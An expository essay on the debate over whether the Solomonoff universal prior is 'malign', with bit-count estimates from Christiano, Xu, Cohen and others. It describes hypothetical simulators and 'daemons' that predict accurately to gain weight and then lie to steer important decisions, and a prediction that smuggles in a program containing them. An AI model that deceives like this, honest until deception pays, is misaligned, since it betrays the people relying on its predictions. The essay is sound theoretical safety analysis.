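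The inhabitants can send through many channels at once, so they don't have to identify a single correct one. If two channels conflict, they can pick one at random in proportion to its weight. If the channels they control have a hundredth of the weight of all the ways of reading their universe, their uncertainty puts them at a disadvantage of log2(100), or about 6.6 bits. Since weight halves with each extra bit of description, a few small regions might account for most of it. Christiano therefore expected the project to leave nearly all of the universe free for other purposes, though the special regions might take on a kind of spiritual significance.

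This would give the simulators a real advantage over the direct program in specifying a location. People put a camera where it is useful to them, and the direct program has to specify that location however long the description is. The simulators can choose the location with the shortest description, but they still have to decide what to send.

### Selection for important predictions

The inhabitants gain influence by controlling a channel only if someone is using the prior and the inhabitants' output matches what that person observes. They would want this influence because whoever controls the predictions can steer the decisions that rest on them. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives the contrived example of a user who asks the prior which program to write and run next. The inhabitants might arrange for the answer to be a program that contains themselves, and so break into the user's universe.

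In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) quotes Christiano's account of how the simulators would choose their targets. They would search the universes they care about for spots where someone is using the universal prior to make important decisions, preferring users whose universal machine favors the simulators' own universe. They would weight each spot by its importance to them, multiplied by the share of the user's prior that falls on the simulators' universe and channel. Then they would pick a spot at random by these weights and send what they expect the user there to observe. To predict this, they would probably have to simulate the user's world. Nostalgebraist objects that no computable world could run the real, uncomputable prior.

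Suppose one decision is worth 10 units to the simulators and their share of that user's prior is a thousandth. Another decision is worth 1,000 units, but their share of that user's prior is only a millionth. The first decision gets a weight of 0.01 and the second 0.001, so the simulators choose the first ten times as often, although the second matters a hundred times as much to them.

Simulators gain an advantage over the direct programs by choosing which data streams to imitate. A direct program exists for every camera and thermometer in every computable world, and for every patch of empty space that someone could read as data. The universal prior spreads its weight over all of these programs, whether or not anybody uses the data. Simulators can ignore the useless streams and give more weight to the rest. If one stream in a million guides a valuable decision, imitating only those streams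 gives each of them a million times as much weight, which is equivalent to shortening the program by about 20 bits. Christiano calls this the anthropic update.

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the later exposition, roughly estimates the saving at 30 to 40 bits. It guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a universal machine that suits a given group of simulators, which saves them 20 to 30 bits. It also guesses, conservatively, that one decision in a thousand is important, which saves another 10.

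### Why imitation keeps its weight

A program that predicts badly loses weight as data arrive. Christiano used a result about log scores to argue that the simulators' weight would not, on average, fall.

Let p be the universal prior for a particular language. Let q be the distribution of the streams that reach people who use p to make important decisions, with the more important decisions counting for more. A predictor's log score on a stream x is the logarithm of the probability it gave to x. Gibbs' inequality states that if the streams really come from q, no predictor has a higher average log score than q itself. The proof takes one line. For any other predictor r,

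Σ q(x) ln(r(x)/q(x)) ≤ Σ q(x) (r(x)/q(x) − 1) = Σ r(x) − Σ q(x) ≤ 0.

The first step holds because ln t is never greater than t − 1. The last step holds because the probabilities in q sum to one and those in r sum to at most one.

Suppose the simulators imitate q, and their programs start with a share w of the prior. After the user observes x, the programs' share is w × q(x)/p(x), so its logarithm changes by log(q(x)/p(x)). Averaged over the important users, this change can't be negative, by the same inequality with p in place of r.

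The inequality holds on average, but not for every user. Suppose important users see only four possible streams, with frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and that a rival program gives each stream a probability of 1/4. Seeing the first stream doubles the odds of the simulators against the rival, seeing the second leaves them unchanged, and seeing either of the last two halves them. The log odds rise by a quarter of a bit on average, but they fall for one user in four. Someone with an unusual stream therefore can't conclude from the inequality that the odds rise in their own case.

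The simulators must also know q very well. If their imitation loses a thousandth of a bit of log score for every bit observed, they have lost 1,000 bits by the millionth bit, which a camera can deliver in under a second. Their share grows on average only if their imitation is closer to q than p is, and p contains the direct programs for the streams they are trying to predict. Christiano could suppose that they imitate q well because the universal prior doesn't penalize long computations, so they have as much time as their universe allows.

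The inequality doesn't determine which program ends up with the largest share. The direct program for the user's camera also predicts the data well, so its share grows too, and data on which the two programs agree don't change the odds between them.

### The initial share

Christiano thought it plausible that the simulators start with more than one part in a million, or one part in a billion, of the prior, which he called an absurdly high number. The estimate depends on the language and assumes that p is doing something interesting, which excludes programs that only print zeros or repeat another trivial pattern. It does not account for the camera's data, so it isn't an estimate of the probability that any particular user is in a simulation.

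One part in a million is about 20 bits, and one part in a billion about 30. Setting the trivial programs aside raises the share of every remaining program by the same factor, which leaves the odds between the simulators and the direct program unchanged. (The guess of 128 bits for a Game of Life world isn't directly comparable, because it sets nothing aside.)

Take a camera whose direct program has a share of 2^−1,000. Suppose that simulators who made no selection would divide their attention among streams in proportion to the shares of the streams' direct programs. Picking out this camera's stream would then take 1,000 bits, plus the bits that specify the simulators. If specifying them takes 25 bits and selection saves 35, their total is 990 bits and their share is 1,024 times the direct program's. The 1,000 bits appear in both totals and cancel, so the simulators have the larger share if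 selection saves more bits than it takes to specify them. The number of bits needed to locate the camera still matters, because selection can't save 35 bits on a stream that takes only 20 to pick out.

If specifying the simulators takes 20 to 30 bits and saves 30 to 40, the prior gives them between one and about a million times the weight of the direct program. If specifying them took 60 bits and saved the same amount, the direct program would have at least a million times their weight. None of these numbers was measured, so the calculation is more useful for showing what the conclusion depends on than for supporting it.

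Christiano thought it unlikely that some other kind of program would have a larger share than either. If a few tens of bits are enough to specify the simulators, a competitor has to be equally simple and make the same selection for important predictions. The obvious candidate is a program without inhabitants that mechanically identifies which streams guide important decisions and predicts them honestly to the end. But it would have to contain a description of p, including the universal machine. Christiano expected that to take far more bits than a simple universe, because even a simple interpreter for a language is much longer than the shortest universes one can write in it. The simulators' program doesn't need to include this description, because the simulators work out for themselves what p is.

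This comparison matters because, if the mechanical program were shorter, most of the weight would still go to a very odd program, but nobody inside it would have a reason to lie.

### Spending weight on a false prediction

Christiano suspected that some simulators would keep making accurate predictions forever. He thought most would have an agenda and would eventually give up part of their weight to gain influence.

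A simulator program can distort a prediction without risking elimination by giving the true bit a low probability instead of zero. When the true bit arrives, the program's weight is multiplied by that probability. Suppose the simulators start ahead by 1,024 to 1, and at each decisive moment they give the true bit a probability of 1/8, while the direct program gives it a probability of 1. Each distortion then divides their lead by 8, a loss of 3 bits. If the two programs agree the rest of the time and no others remain, the simulators still lead by 2 to 1 after three distortions but trail by 4 to 1 after the fourth.

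| False prediction | Simulators' odds before | Probability the user gives to the true bit | Simulators' odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,024 to 1 | 12.6% | 128 to 1 |
| Second | 128 to 1 | 13.2% | 16 to 1 |
| Third | 16 to 1 | 17.6% | 2 to 1 |
| Fourth | 2 to 1 | 41.7% | 1 to 4 |

The simulators mislead the user four times before the direct program outweighs theirs. The user's probabilities for the true bits fall short of one by about 3.1 in total, well below the error bound of 693 for a 1,000-bit direct program.

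The size of the simulators' lead limits the damage they can do. In this example the direct program starts with 1/1,025 of the weight and predicts every bit correctly, so the product of the probabilities the user gives to the true bits cannot fall below 1/1,025. By the halving argument behind the error bound, the user can therefore give the true bit a probability of one half or less at most ten times, roughly once for each bit of the lead. But if the user is choosing between actions, a false prediction about an action they then avoid does not reduce the simulators' weight, because no observation contradicts it.

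*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* argues that the simulators' program needs no extra instructions to predict correctly at first and lie later. The program specifies a universe and a way of reading it, and the inhabitants of that universe decide when to lie. It therefore avoids the penalty that the error bound's logic seems to impose on a program with a built-in switch. Naming one of the first billion bits as the moment to switch takes about 30 bits, which would make such a program about a billion times less probable than the same program without the switch. Until the simulators start lying, no one can tell from the data whether they mean to stay honest or are waiting.

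### Christiano on practical systems

Christiano's argument concerns a predictor that disregards computing time, and he did not claim that any working AI had this problem. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post points out that Christiano says several times in the 2016 essay that its connection to real algorithms is unclear. In his comments on Arbital, Christiano had said that he didn't think such problems should be the focus for now. He sympathized with AI researchers who regarded them as a distraction from more ordinary ways AI could fail.

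Christiano returned to the subject in a 2018 post, *Open question*, about what he calls daemons. A daemon is a consequentialist that arises inside a prediction algorithm and predicts well only while this serves its own goals. He wrote that he was "pretty convinced" that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff induction, and he attributed this to its unlimited computing power. He only suspected that they were also a problem, in a different form, for some more realistic learning processes, such as human evolution. He thought the problem could probably be patched, but he regarded it as one of the major open questions in making AI systems safe if they are built with roughly existing methods.

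He also suspected that selecting algorithms for computational efficiency alone would not produce daemons. A daemon uses computation to decide whether to predict well, and a smaller circuit could predict without that step. But he had no proof, and he noted that almost all realistic learning methods also favor simplicity.

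## Objections and first estimates, 2018 to 2020

In July 2018 Vlad Mikulik, who had long found Christiano's essay confusing, reduced it to one premise and one conclusion. The premise is that for some strings, a program that simulates a reasoner who chooses to output the string is shorter than the program that produces it directly. The conclusion is that programs with such reasoners supply most of the weight of those strings, which follows if they are shorter by more than a few bits. It remains unsettled which strings satisfy the premise.

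Mikulik found it easy to believe that reasoners inside programs could raise the probability of strings that nobody will ever observe. One such string is a camera's record up to today followed by a particular false continuation. Suppose the direct program for the true record takes 1,000 bits, and the simplest program without a reasoner for the false record takes 1,300, because it must also describe where and how the record goes wrong. A third program might contain a reasoner with a goal, who searches through possible worlds, finds the camera and works out which false continuation would serve that goal. If this program takes 1,150 bits, the reasoner makes the false record 2^150 times as probable as it would otherwise be. But the true record is still 2^150 times as probable as the false one, so someone predicting the camera's record would not notice the reasoner's influence.

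A reasoner written directly into a program needs a simple goal because the program has to specify it, whereas Christiano's simulators evolve their goals inside a computed world. Mikulik saw these simulators as a way to reach a much stronger result, that the false record is about as probable as the true one. He found that result plausible for some strings but doubted that simulators quite dominate the prior. He mainly doubted their motive, since hardly anyone would ever act on the true universal prior, and simulators who realize this have little reason to devote resources to influencing it.

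### When to start reading

One commenter on Mikulik's post objected that the simulators would need too much time. They would have to evolve and study the prior before the program started reading their output, and specifying such a late start might take a huge number of bits.

Christiano answered in 2016 that some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Mikulik added that the direct program also has to specify a starting time. At a precision of one millisecond, picking one moment out of the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang takes about 69 bits. The direct program can't use a rounder number, because the camera's starting time is fixed. The simulators can wait for whichever late moment has the shortest description, provided their civilization lasts that long, so they may need fewer bits to specify the time.

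The commenter also suggested a way to avoid naming a time. The program could monitor one place in the simulators' world and start reading after a trigger pattern appears there. If the place otherwise shows random-looking bits, a given 100-bit pattern would appear by chance only about once in 2^100 (about 10^30) readings, so the simulators would have about that long to think before sending it. The pattern has to be easy to describe but rare in nature. The first hundred binary digits of pi would probably work. A hundred zeros in a row would be a poor choice because an empty patch of space might produce them. The direct program could also use a trigger, such as the first current in the camera's wire.

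### Are important strings simple?

Another commenter objected that to aim at the right string, a program containing a deceiver must specify everything the direct program specifies, and the deceiver as well. A defender of Christiano's argument replied that the deceiver picks at random among the strings worth influencing, which saves about 50 bits if only one string in a quadrillion qualifies.

The commenter still objected that if predicting a string is useful, there should be a simple reason why, and that reason should itself provide a short way to compute the string without a deceiver. The commenter also argued that processes that take many bits to specify are rare, so predicting them is seldom useful.

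The defender's counterexample was a camera that a robot uses to make decisions. Its position is no simpler to specify than any other spot on Earth, although it matters far more. This seems right about the position, but a short program could still find important cameras by what people do with them. The defender conceded this and added that the whole question depended on the constants. Whether such a program is shorter than a simulator program depends on how much code it takes to express "important to someone who uses this prior".

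### X4vier's "weak arguments"

X4vier wrote the earliest post in LessWrong's index of the subject, in June 2018, and described its objections as weak. X4vier thought that the simulators would struggle to control any simple output channel, because most simple channels start at the beginning of time, before life exists. Christiano replied that "the bits that go into a camera" is hardly a simple channel either, and he couldn't see how the camera would win. X4vier pointed out that this only shows that the two sides do equally badly, whereas Christiano needed the simulators to do better.

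Christiano then pointed to the advantages he had claimed for them in 2016, which come from being able to choose both their channel and their targets.

X4vier also suspected that manipulating the prior wouldn't be worth the effort. Many civilizations with opposing values would compete for a small influence over someone else's beliefs, and they might prefer to use their computing power for something they enjoy, such as simulating happy copies of themselves. Christiano replied that competition discourages manipulation only once there is already a lot of manipulation. A newcomer can gain a lot of influence if the prior is still mostly free of manipulation, so if newcomers can't, the prior is already malign.

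In a simple model of Christiano's reply, the honest programs have 10 units of weight, and each civilization that joins adds 1 unit. The civilizations compete for a prize worth 1,000 times the resources needed to join, and each expects a share of the prize equal to its share of the total weight. The first to join expects 1,000/11, or about 91 times what it spends. Joining remains worthwhile until 990 civilizations have joined, when they have 99% of the weight. But if the prize is worth only 10 times the resources needed to join, the first civilization expects to get back 10/11 of what it spends, so none joins. The reply therefore works only if influence over other worlds is worth much more than the resources needed to obtain it. X4vier accepted the replies.

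### The lexical update

Christiano's simulators prefer users whose universal machine gives the simulators' own world a short program. In January 2020 another pseudonymous author, interstice, called this preference the lexical update and questioned whether it saves any bits. The simulators' world is simple on the user's machine, but the user's own world may be simple on a quite different one. The simulators seemed to need bits to adopt the user's idea of what matters and more bits to find the user's world.

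Christiano answered by breaking the costs into probabilities. Call the user's machine U′, and write U′(world) for the weight that U′ gives to the user's world. Singling out the user directly has the weight

U′(world) × P(important prediction | world) × P(uses U′ | important prediction) × P(this user | uses U′).

The simulators can guess that their target uses U′, because U′ is the kind of machine on which their own world is short. For them the weight is

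U′(world) × P(this user | uses U′).

The two middle factors drop out. If one prediction in a million is important, and one important prediction in a thousand uses U′, the simulators save about 20 bits on the first factor and 10 on the second. The net saving is this total minus the bits needed to describe the simulators' own world.

This persuaded interstice, who restated the result for a mechanical competitor, a hypothetical short program that can list every place where someone bases important decisions on a given universal prior. Using the program on the right prior would require a description of U′ written in the language of U′ itself. The simulators save the entire length of that description, as Christiano had already argued in 2016.

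The lexical update is small if civilizations tend to choose the same machine. For example, if half of all important predictions use U′, the saving is one bit instead of ten.

### Sixteen bytes for a world

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gathered the arguments and objections in October 2020. It is also the source of the example in which programmers type every letter ten times. In that example, the exec command lets them switch to ordinary Python with very few extra keystrokes. Xu notes that even without exec, a programmer could save typing by first writing an interpreter for a better language. If the interpreter took 5,000 keystrokes, it would save typing for any program longer than about 556 letters.

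He also uses the example to make a point about safety. Suppose python^10 blocked some dangerous operation that ordinary Python allows. The block would not protect someone who always ran the shortest program for a task, because nearly all those programs go through exec. Similarly, someone may choose the universal prior for its good properties and still get most predictions from inside another world that lacks those properties.

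Xu then estimated the length of a program for such a world, using the Game of Life.

| Part of the program | Xu's figure | What he bases it on |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of Life | 4 to 6 bytes | The shortest of several known programs |
| Starting pattern | 8 bytes | An 8-by-8 square of cells, one bit each |
| Readout | 2 bytes | One easily named cell, read at a large and easily named interval |

The total is 14 to 16 bytes, and he gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range for a world with consequentialists. That is 80 to 8,000 bits, so a 10-byte world has 2^7,920 times the weight of a 1,000-byte world.

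The six bytes come from code golf, a pastime in which programmers compete to write the shortest program. Other entries for Life take 32, 39 and 96 bytes in other languages. A rule for Life has to cover only 18 cases, since a cell is either alive or dead and has zero to eight living neighbors. At one bit per case, the rule fits into 18 bits. A program also needs a grid, a way to count neighbors and a way to update all the cells simultaneously, and in the six-byte version most of that must be built into the language. Life is the same in every version, but going from the 96-byte program to the six-byte one multiplies its weight by 2^720.

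Changing the machine that defines the prior can reverse results. Leike and Hutter consider a measure of intelligence that scores an agent on all computable tasks and weights the tasks by a universal prior. AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if the measure uses a different universal prior from AIXI's own.

Xu chose the smallest figure because simulators can concentrate on users whose machines make their world short. But each user has only one machine. If Life takes 96 bytes on that machine, Xu's program takes 106 bytes for this user, even if Life takes only six bytes on another machine. The user should instead look for the shortest inhabited world of any kind on their own machine. Xu could reply that a machine on which Life is long probably makes some other inhabited world short, and that his argument requires only one such world. That may well be true, but the code-golf figures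 are no evidence for it.

The starting pattern is harder to check. Xu mentions that a ten-cell pattern in Life can grow forever and that a 12-cell pattern copies itself in a variant called HighLife, but neither pattern evolves. An 8-by-8 square allows about 1.8 × 10^19 patterns, and Xu, who says he isn't an expert, guesses that at least one of them leads to intelligent life.

There may be a simpler starting pattern than a lucky square. The tiny counting program that Hutter discusses produces every finite string of bits, and a similar program could fill an infinite grid with every finite pattern. That grid would contain every self-copying machine that can exist in Life. Such a machine would still have to survive the debris around it, and its descendants might have to travel very far to reach a cell that is easy to specify.

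### A million bytes for a decision

Xu weighs this against the conditions for an important decision, which are that the user's data must imply that somebody is using the universal prior, on a particular machine, to decide something that matters. He guesses that this takes at least about a million bytes. A world of consequentialists uses only 10 to 1,000 of these bytes, which would leave nearly all the rest for details that make its inhabitants want to influence this particular decision. He admits that this reasoning may be backwards.

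Xu's estimate of a million bytes looks far too high. Xu reaches it by listing filters: most programs don't compute a universe, most universes have no observers, not all observers discover the prior, few decisions are important, fewer of those use the prior, and fewer still use the right version. Even if each of these six filters let through only one case in a billion, together they would take about 180 bits, or less than 23 bytes. The raw data could reasonably be a million bytes long, but the shortest program that prints them can be much shorter. Hutter guessed that all the laws of physics would take about 2,000 bytes, and finding the camera might add a few hundred more.

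Some of the data may be noise that no law predicts. Every program that prints the data, or assigns them a probability, then needs the same number of bits to account for that noise, so the noise cancels when one compares programs. Simulators have to match the user's data just as the direct program does, so they can't use the bits this requires to describe themselves.

Without the spare room, Xu's own figures seem to count against his view. In the earlier comparison, the direct program took 1,000 bits. The simulator program took 990, because selection saved 35 bits and specifying the simulators added 25. Replacing those 25 bits with Xu's 128 raises the simulator program to 1,093 bits, so the direct program is favored by 2^93 to 1.

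One reply in the 2018 discussion of Mikulik's post is that the direct program must also specify a world that can support life. Suppose all the worlds with life together have a share of 2^−100 of the prior. Placing the simulators in one of them then takes 100 bits. But the simulators imitate only data from worlds with life, since nobody uses the prior anywhere else, and ignoring all the other worlds saves 100 bits on each stream they imitate. The two amounts cancel, so the difficulty of specifying life no longer matters.

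The simulators keep the 35 bits they save by choosing among inhabited worlds and decisions. They lose about 10 if only one civilization in a thousand takes part, and about 7 if they control a hundredth of the ways of reading their world. This leaves 18 bits, or odds of about 262,000 to 1 in their favor. If selection saved them only 15 bits, the odds would be 4 to 1 against them. The size of a Game of Life program, the only part of this estimate that people have measured, therefore matters least. The conclusion depends on what fraction of civilizations takes part and how selective they are.

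One later reviewer of Xu's essay complained that verbal arguments make it hard to estimate the quantities involved. He wanted at least rough numbers for how many programs below one length contain worlds of consequentialists, and how many below another length contain people who use the prior. He noted that these might be the same programs, because anyone who could use the prior would need a world that allows enormous computations.

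### Channels, costs and late switches

Xu also collected five objections and answered each. Like X4vier, he considers channels that the simulators can't reach. The simplest places to read from are probably beyond our control, because most of our universe is too far away for us ever to affect. He answers, as Christiano did, that a program only has to be simple compared with others that predict equally well. The simplest places are also easier to reach in some worlds than in others. In a Game of Life that starts from one small pattern, life is near the middle of the grid, where the cells are easiest to name, but in the grid filled by counting, it might start almost anywhere.

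A channel may instead be too fast. A very simple program reads one cell at every clock tick, and no machine inside the world could simulate the Earth quickly enough to set that cell each time. Xu replies that the simulators could finish the simulation first and broadcast the stored result later. If it is still physically impossible to change a cell at will on every tick, the simulators would have to use a slower channel. Reading only every thousandth tick would lengthen the program by roughly ten bits.

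The next objection is that the simulators have to account for the computation they use, even though the universal prior doesn't penalize it. To influence anyone, they have to simulate other universes and work out how people there will use the prior. Xu replies that they need to do this only once and can then use the results in many universes. Worlds with a great deal of computing power could also simulate simpler worlds using only a small share of it.

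The simulators would need much more computation if the predictions depended on exact historical detail. In his exchange with X4vier, Christiano thought this was the hardest part of their task, harder than searching through possible universes. If they didn't have enough computation to reproduce history exactly, they would mispredict some of the real data and lose weight, and the universal prior might be benign. He didn't think this would reassure someone who can reason about the prior but not compute it. Such a person is no better than the simulators at telling an exact history from a good imitation.

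The claim that a later switch to lying adds length to the program fails because the inhabitants choose when to switch. That doesn't establish how many of them will lie. A world whose inhabitants value accurate prediction for its own sake may have just as short a program, and Xu considers such beings when he asks who would bother to predict unimportant data. The balance between honest and dishonest simulators therefore depends on which motives are common among civilizations, and we can infer little about that from program length.

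A reviewer argued that enough data would still protect the predictor from simulators. With enough data, the universal prior predicts as well as the best program in any computable world, so simulators couldn't keep their influence in the long run. The reviewer saw an exception where the world contains the predictor or reacts to its predictions, because the predictor isn't computable and the guarantee no longer applies. He concluded that a good general theory of predictors inside their own worlds would remove the problem. Another participant doubted this, because simulators could give false predictions only for important decisions on which no feedback ever arrives, and extra training data would never expose them.

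### Influences that cancel

The last of the five objections is that simulators with different values will push a decision in opposite directions. If they expect the effects to cancel, they may not try to influence it. Xu gives two reasons to think the effects won't cancel. Weight falls so quickly with length that one world may outweigh all competing worlds combined. Simulators with different values also care about different decisions, so few of them may compete to influence any particular one.

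Even 100 worlds of equal weight could share a decision. Xu suggests that each act with a probability of 1%, which would give each a hundredth of the resources in expectation. This is wasteful if the worlds draw independently, because exactly one acts only 37% of the time. None acts another 37% of the time, and two or more conflict in the remaining 26%. A common lottery would avoid this, but the worlds can't communicate, so each would have to work out the same lottery and trust the others to follow it. Xu thinks they might manage this, or even form alliances that push in an agreed direction.

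Cancellation wouldn't necessarily help the user either. Suppose simulators have 99.9% of the weight, split evenly between predicting a 1 and a 0, while the direct program correctly predicts a 1. The user then gets a probability of just over 50% for the true bit. The user is safe only if the simulators expect a stalemate and so don't interfere.

Refusing to use the prior might have the same effect. If people decide that it's too dangerous for important decisions, other civilizations may decide the same, and simulators would then have nothing to influence. Xu recognizes that this fails if some worlds don't notice the danger. In a world with huge computing power, someone might start making decisions with a close approximation of the prior as soon as they discovered the idea. Simulators who took over such a world could also use it to influence other worlds, though Xu couldn't tell whether this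 would add much to their power.

Xu was cautious about what this means in practice. A commenter pointed out that somebody might use the universal prior to test a random number generator on 64-bit strings, and no alien would care about the result. A prior shaped by worlds full of plants, animals and wheels might even compress photographs better. Xu agreed that the universal prior is so hard to approximate that its malignity probably doesn't matter, but he thought similar arguments applied in cases that do matter.

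### Choosing the machine at random

Xu discusses two changes to the prior that might reduce the simulators' influence. The first is a speed prior, which would penalize their long computations, though Kosoy, in a review of the essay, expected the problem to survive this change. The second is to choose the universal machine at random, by making it depend on very precise historical data. Simulators would then need to simulate that history exactly to learn which machine a user had.

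The proposal gives simulators less reason to target the user. Suppose the user picks one of 2^20 machines (about a million) at random, and a group of simulators has a short program on only one of them. The group must then multiply the value of this user's decision by a millionth when it decides where to spend its effort. This removes 20 bits from the group's advantage, which is about the lower end of Xu's guess for what simulators save by targeting suitable machines. The group keeps the roughly 10 bits it saves by ignoring unimportant decisions.

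Xu says the proposal assumes that simulating exact history takes a lot of computation, which may not be true in every universe, and that simulators in different universes cannot cooperate. If they can cooperate, each group could agree to pursue a shared compromise whenever the user draws a machine on which that group has a short program. Some group would have a short program on almost any machine, so together they would have nearly as much to gain as before.

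## The dispute over bits between Cohen and Christiano, 2021

The objections of 2018 to 2020 mostly concerned whether simulators would bother to influence the universal prior and how many bits they would save. In 2021 Michael Cohen, an AI researcher then at the University of Oxford, argued that simulators couldn't influence it deliberately because they could never find out which part of their world the program prints. Christiano disagreed, and after a long exchange the two were comparing estimates, in bits, for each step of the simulators' plan.

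### The write-only tape

Cohen imagined a Turing machine with a read-only input tape, a write-only output tape, and several read-write work tapes. The input tape holds random bits, so each machine produces different outputs with different probabilities. In this version, the universal prior is a mixture of all such machines. For concreteness, Cohen gave the machines with n internal states a combined weight of 6/(π²n²) and divided it equally among them. One-state machines together get about 61% of the weight, and ten-state machines about 0.6%. Since there are vastly more ten-state machines, each of them gets only a tiny share.

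A world with inhabitants is a pattern on the work tapes. The machine never reads its output tape, so nothing written there can affect that world. The inhabitants could work out all of their physics and still have no evidence about the output. Even if one work tape carried an exact copy of the output, nothing would mark that tape as special.

Cohen added a symmetry argument. For any machine that writes a 1 on the output tape in some situation, there is another with the same instructions except that it writes a 0 there. The two machines have the same number of states, so they have the same weight, and their inhabitants live identical lives. An inhabitant who wants the next output bit to be a 1 therefore cannot do anything to make a 1 more likely.

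He quantified this ignorance. With ten states, two work tapes, one input tape and binary symbols, a machine can be in 80 situations. In each one it can write a 0, a 1 or nothing, which makes 3^80 possible output rules. If all of them are equally likely, the probability of guessing the right one is about 2^-127, or 127 bits, however intelligent the guesser is.

If the inhabitants suppose that somebody is running their machine to predict something, they can infer from their own existence that its output has matched the data so far. Cohen thought this would discourage them from interfering. If the output came from one simple part of their world, a much simpler machine could produce it without simulating the rest, so they should expect the output to depend on complicated features of their society that are hard to change. Their best policy would be to carry on as usual. A deliberate false prediction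 would end the simulation, and most inhabitants would oppose that.

### Signals and cameras

Christiano answered with a story, told from the point of view of a civilization that discovers its physics is a Turing machine with 22 states. The civilization has already simulated astronomical numbers of others, and it knows that perhaps one in a million of them uses something like Turing machines to define a universal prior. It sees nothing especially natural about such machines, so it takes the discovery as a clue that it may exist mainly in the thoughts of someone reasoning about a universal prior. It spends a billion billion years of research on the possibility, a tiny fraction of its resources. Then it starts sending signals through every output channel it can control with little effort, without ever learning whether any of them works.

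Christiano had in mind a user who reasons about the prior in the abstract, so nobody has to be running this civilization, and its members have no simulation to preserve. He acknowledged that this creates another difficulty, because the signals work only if the user's reasoning reflects what the civilization would actually do. If few civilizations act on that basis, the simulators get correspondingly less weight, and if none do, the argument fails. He thought the argument worked best for a user who simulates the early history of civilizations to check whether they commit to such a plan.

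Christiano agreed that the inhabitants can't know exactly how the output tape works, but he didn't think the symmetry argument lowered their odds against the direct program. For every program that reads the camera correctly, an equally likely one prints the camera's bits flipped. The symmetry therefore halves the direct program's weight too, and the odds stay the same.

The symmetry also does not make a signal backfire. Suppose the camera has recorded 0110 and the simulators want the user to expect a 1 next, so they send 01101. A machine that reads the signal as intended prints 01101, and its counterpart that flips every bit prints 10010. The user's first observation, a 0, rules out the counterpart, and the remaining machines all predict a 1. Christiano granted that nobody can raise the overall proportion of 1s in the prior, but the simulators only need to make the true record followed by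 a 1 more probable than the true record followed by a 0.

The 3^80 output rules don't settle the matter either, because none of them prints a camera's record. A machine needs many extra states to find and read a camera, so the relevant comparison is between that number of states and the number it would need to read a deliberate signal.

Christiano thought the signal would take far fewer bits to specify than the camera's data. He imagined a world whose physics is the Game of Life. The camera's data there might be the magnetization of part of a hard drive, spread over an irregular and moving pattern of cells that means something only to people who know how hard drives work. A civilization that understood its physics could put the same data into the successive states of one cell and repeat it in a huge number of other places and formats. In a more realistic physics, it could use the most energetic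 events in the universe or arrange clumps of matter as large as stars. It could also build cameras, so it has all the camera maker's options and many more.

Christiano saw two advantages for the camera. It comes earlier in history, and its world has fewer other interesting things for a rule to find. He thought both effects were tiny and challenged Cohen to describe a rule for reading a camera that Christiano couldn't beat with a simpler rule for reading a signal.

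Cohen conceded that writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere in the world makes it somewhat more likely that the output contains that string, because the output rule is probably simple relative to the world. The inhabitants are therefore not totally ignorant, contrary to his first claim. He still thought they would have very little control.

### Acting with a small probability

A civilization might not want to spend much on such an uncertain project. Christiano suggested that it could go ahead with a probability of 1% and otherwise ignore the idea. It would then cut its expected spending by a factor of 100 but lose about 7 bits of weight.

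Cohen objected that this lowers the benefit as much as the expense. If a $100 pair of shoes is too expensive, a 1% chance of buying them costs only $1 on average, but gives only a 1% chance of getting them.

Christiano replied that influence doesn't rise in proportion to weight. If simulators have 1,000 times the weight of the direct program, they have 99.9% of the total. If they act only half the time, the odds fall to 500 to 1 and their share falls to 99.8%, so they save half the resources while losing a tenth of a percentage point.

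This works only for simulators who are already far ahead. At odds of 1,000 to 1, acting with a probability of 1% leaves them at 10 to 1, or 91% of the total. At odds of 10 to 1, the same choice leaves them at 1 to 10, or 9%. Christiano recognized that it also fails if other simulators are competing for the same user or if, as Cohen thought, some other program has more weight than the direct one.

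### Cohen's ledger

Cohen's candidate was the mechanical program that Christiano had considered in 2016, which selects important data streams and predicts them honestly. Cohen estimated how many bits this program and the simulators each need. Each range is where he was 50% confident his estimate would end up after another hour of thought.

| What the program needs | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
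| A world where beings with preferences arise | 18 | 10 to 50 |
| No output before those beings are ready | 18 | 10 to 30 |
| Correct guesses about a channel they can control | 40 | 18 to 150 |
| A decision to imitate important data streams | 15 | 8 to 35 |
| A decision to lie at some point | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| **Total for simulators who lie** | **96** | |
| **Mechanical program** | **30** | 18 to 100 |

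The gap is 66 bits, so the mechanical program has about 7 × 10^19 times the weight of the lying simulators. Cohen left out the bits needed to get past trivial programs, such as one that prints only zeros, because he would have added the same number to both sides. This omission makes his 18 bits for an inhabited world hard to compare with Xu's estimates in bytes.

The second entry is 18 bits for the late start that the simulators need, which means that about one suitable machine in 262,000 stays silent for long enough. The 40 bits for guessing the channel mean that the machine prints the simulators' signals in only about one case in a trillion. Those 40 bits are what remains of Cohen's original claim that the simulators couldn't control their output at all.

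The last two entries for the simulators concern their motives. One entry, of 15 bits, means that about one civilization in 33,000 decides to imitate the data of important users. Cohen explained the other, of 5 bits, by guessing that 31 of every 32 civilizations that try to influence their output do so because they think their survival depends on matching the data, and those 31 never lie. Together the two entries imply that about one civilization in a million carries out Christiano's whole plan, which Christiano found surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible".

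The 5 bits for lying shouldn't count when the question is whether an agent's data come from simulators at all, since that includes honest simulators. Without those bits, the gap on Cohen's figures is 61 bits, which hardly changes the answer.

The uncertainty matters more, because the ranges do not exclude either side's conclusion. If every entry for the simulators is at the bottom of its range and the mechanical program is at the top of its own, the simulators need 47 bits, 53 fewer than the mechanical program's 100. Cohen thought the entries were fairly correlated, which makes this combination unlikely.

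### Why the camera's own cost cancels

Christiano's argument had started with the bits needed to locate the camera, but Cohen left them out of the ledger because the simulators and the mechanical program both sample from the same collection of important data streams, and both have to pick out this particular one. Suppose that this takes 965 bits, which is the 1,000 bits of the earlier camera example minus the 35 that selection saves. The simulator program then takes 96 + 965 = 1,061 bits and the mechanical program takes 30 + 965 = 995, so the gap is still 66 bits, and it stays the same however hard the camera is to locate.

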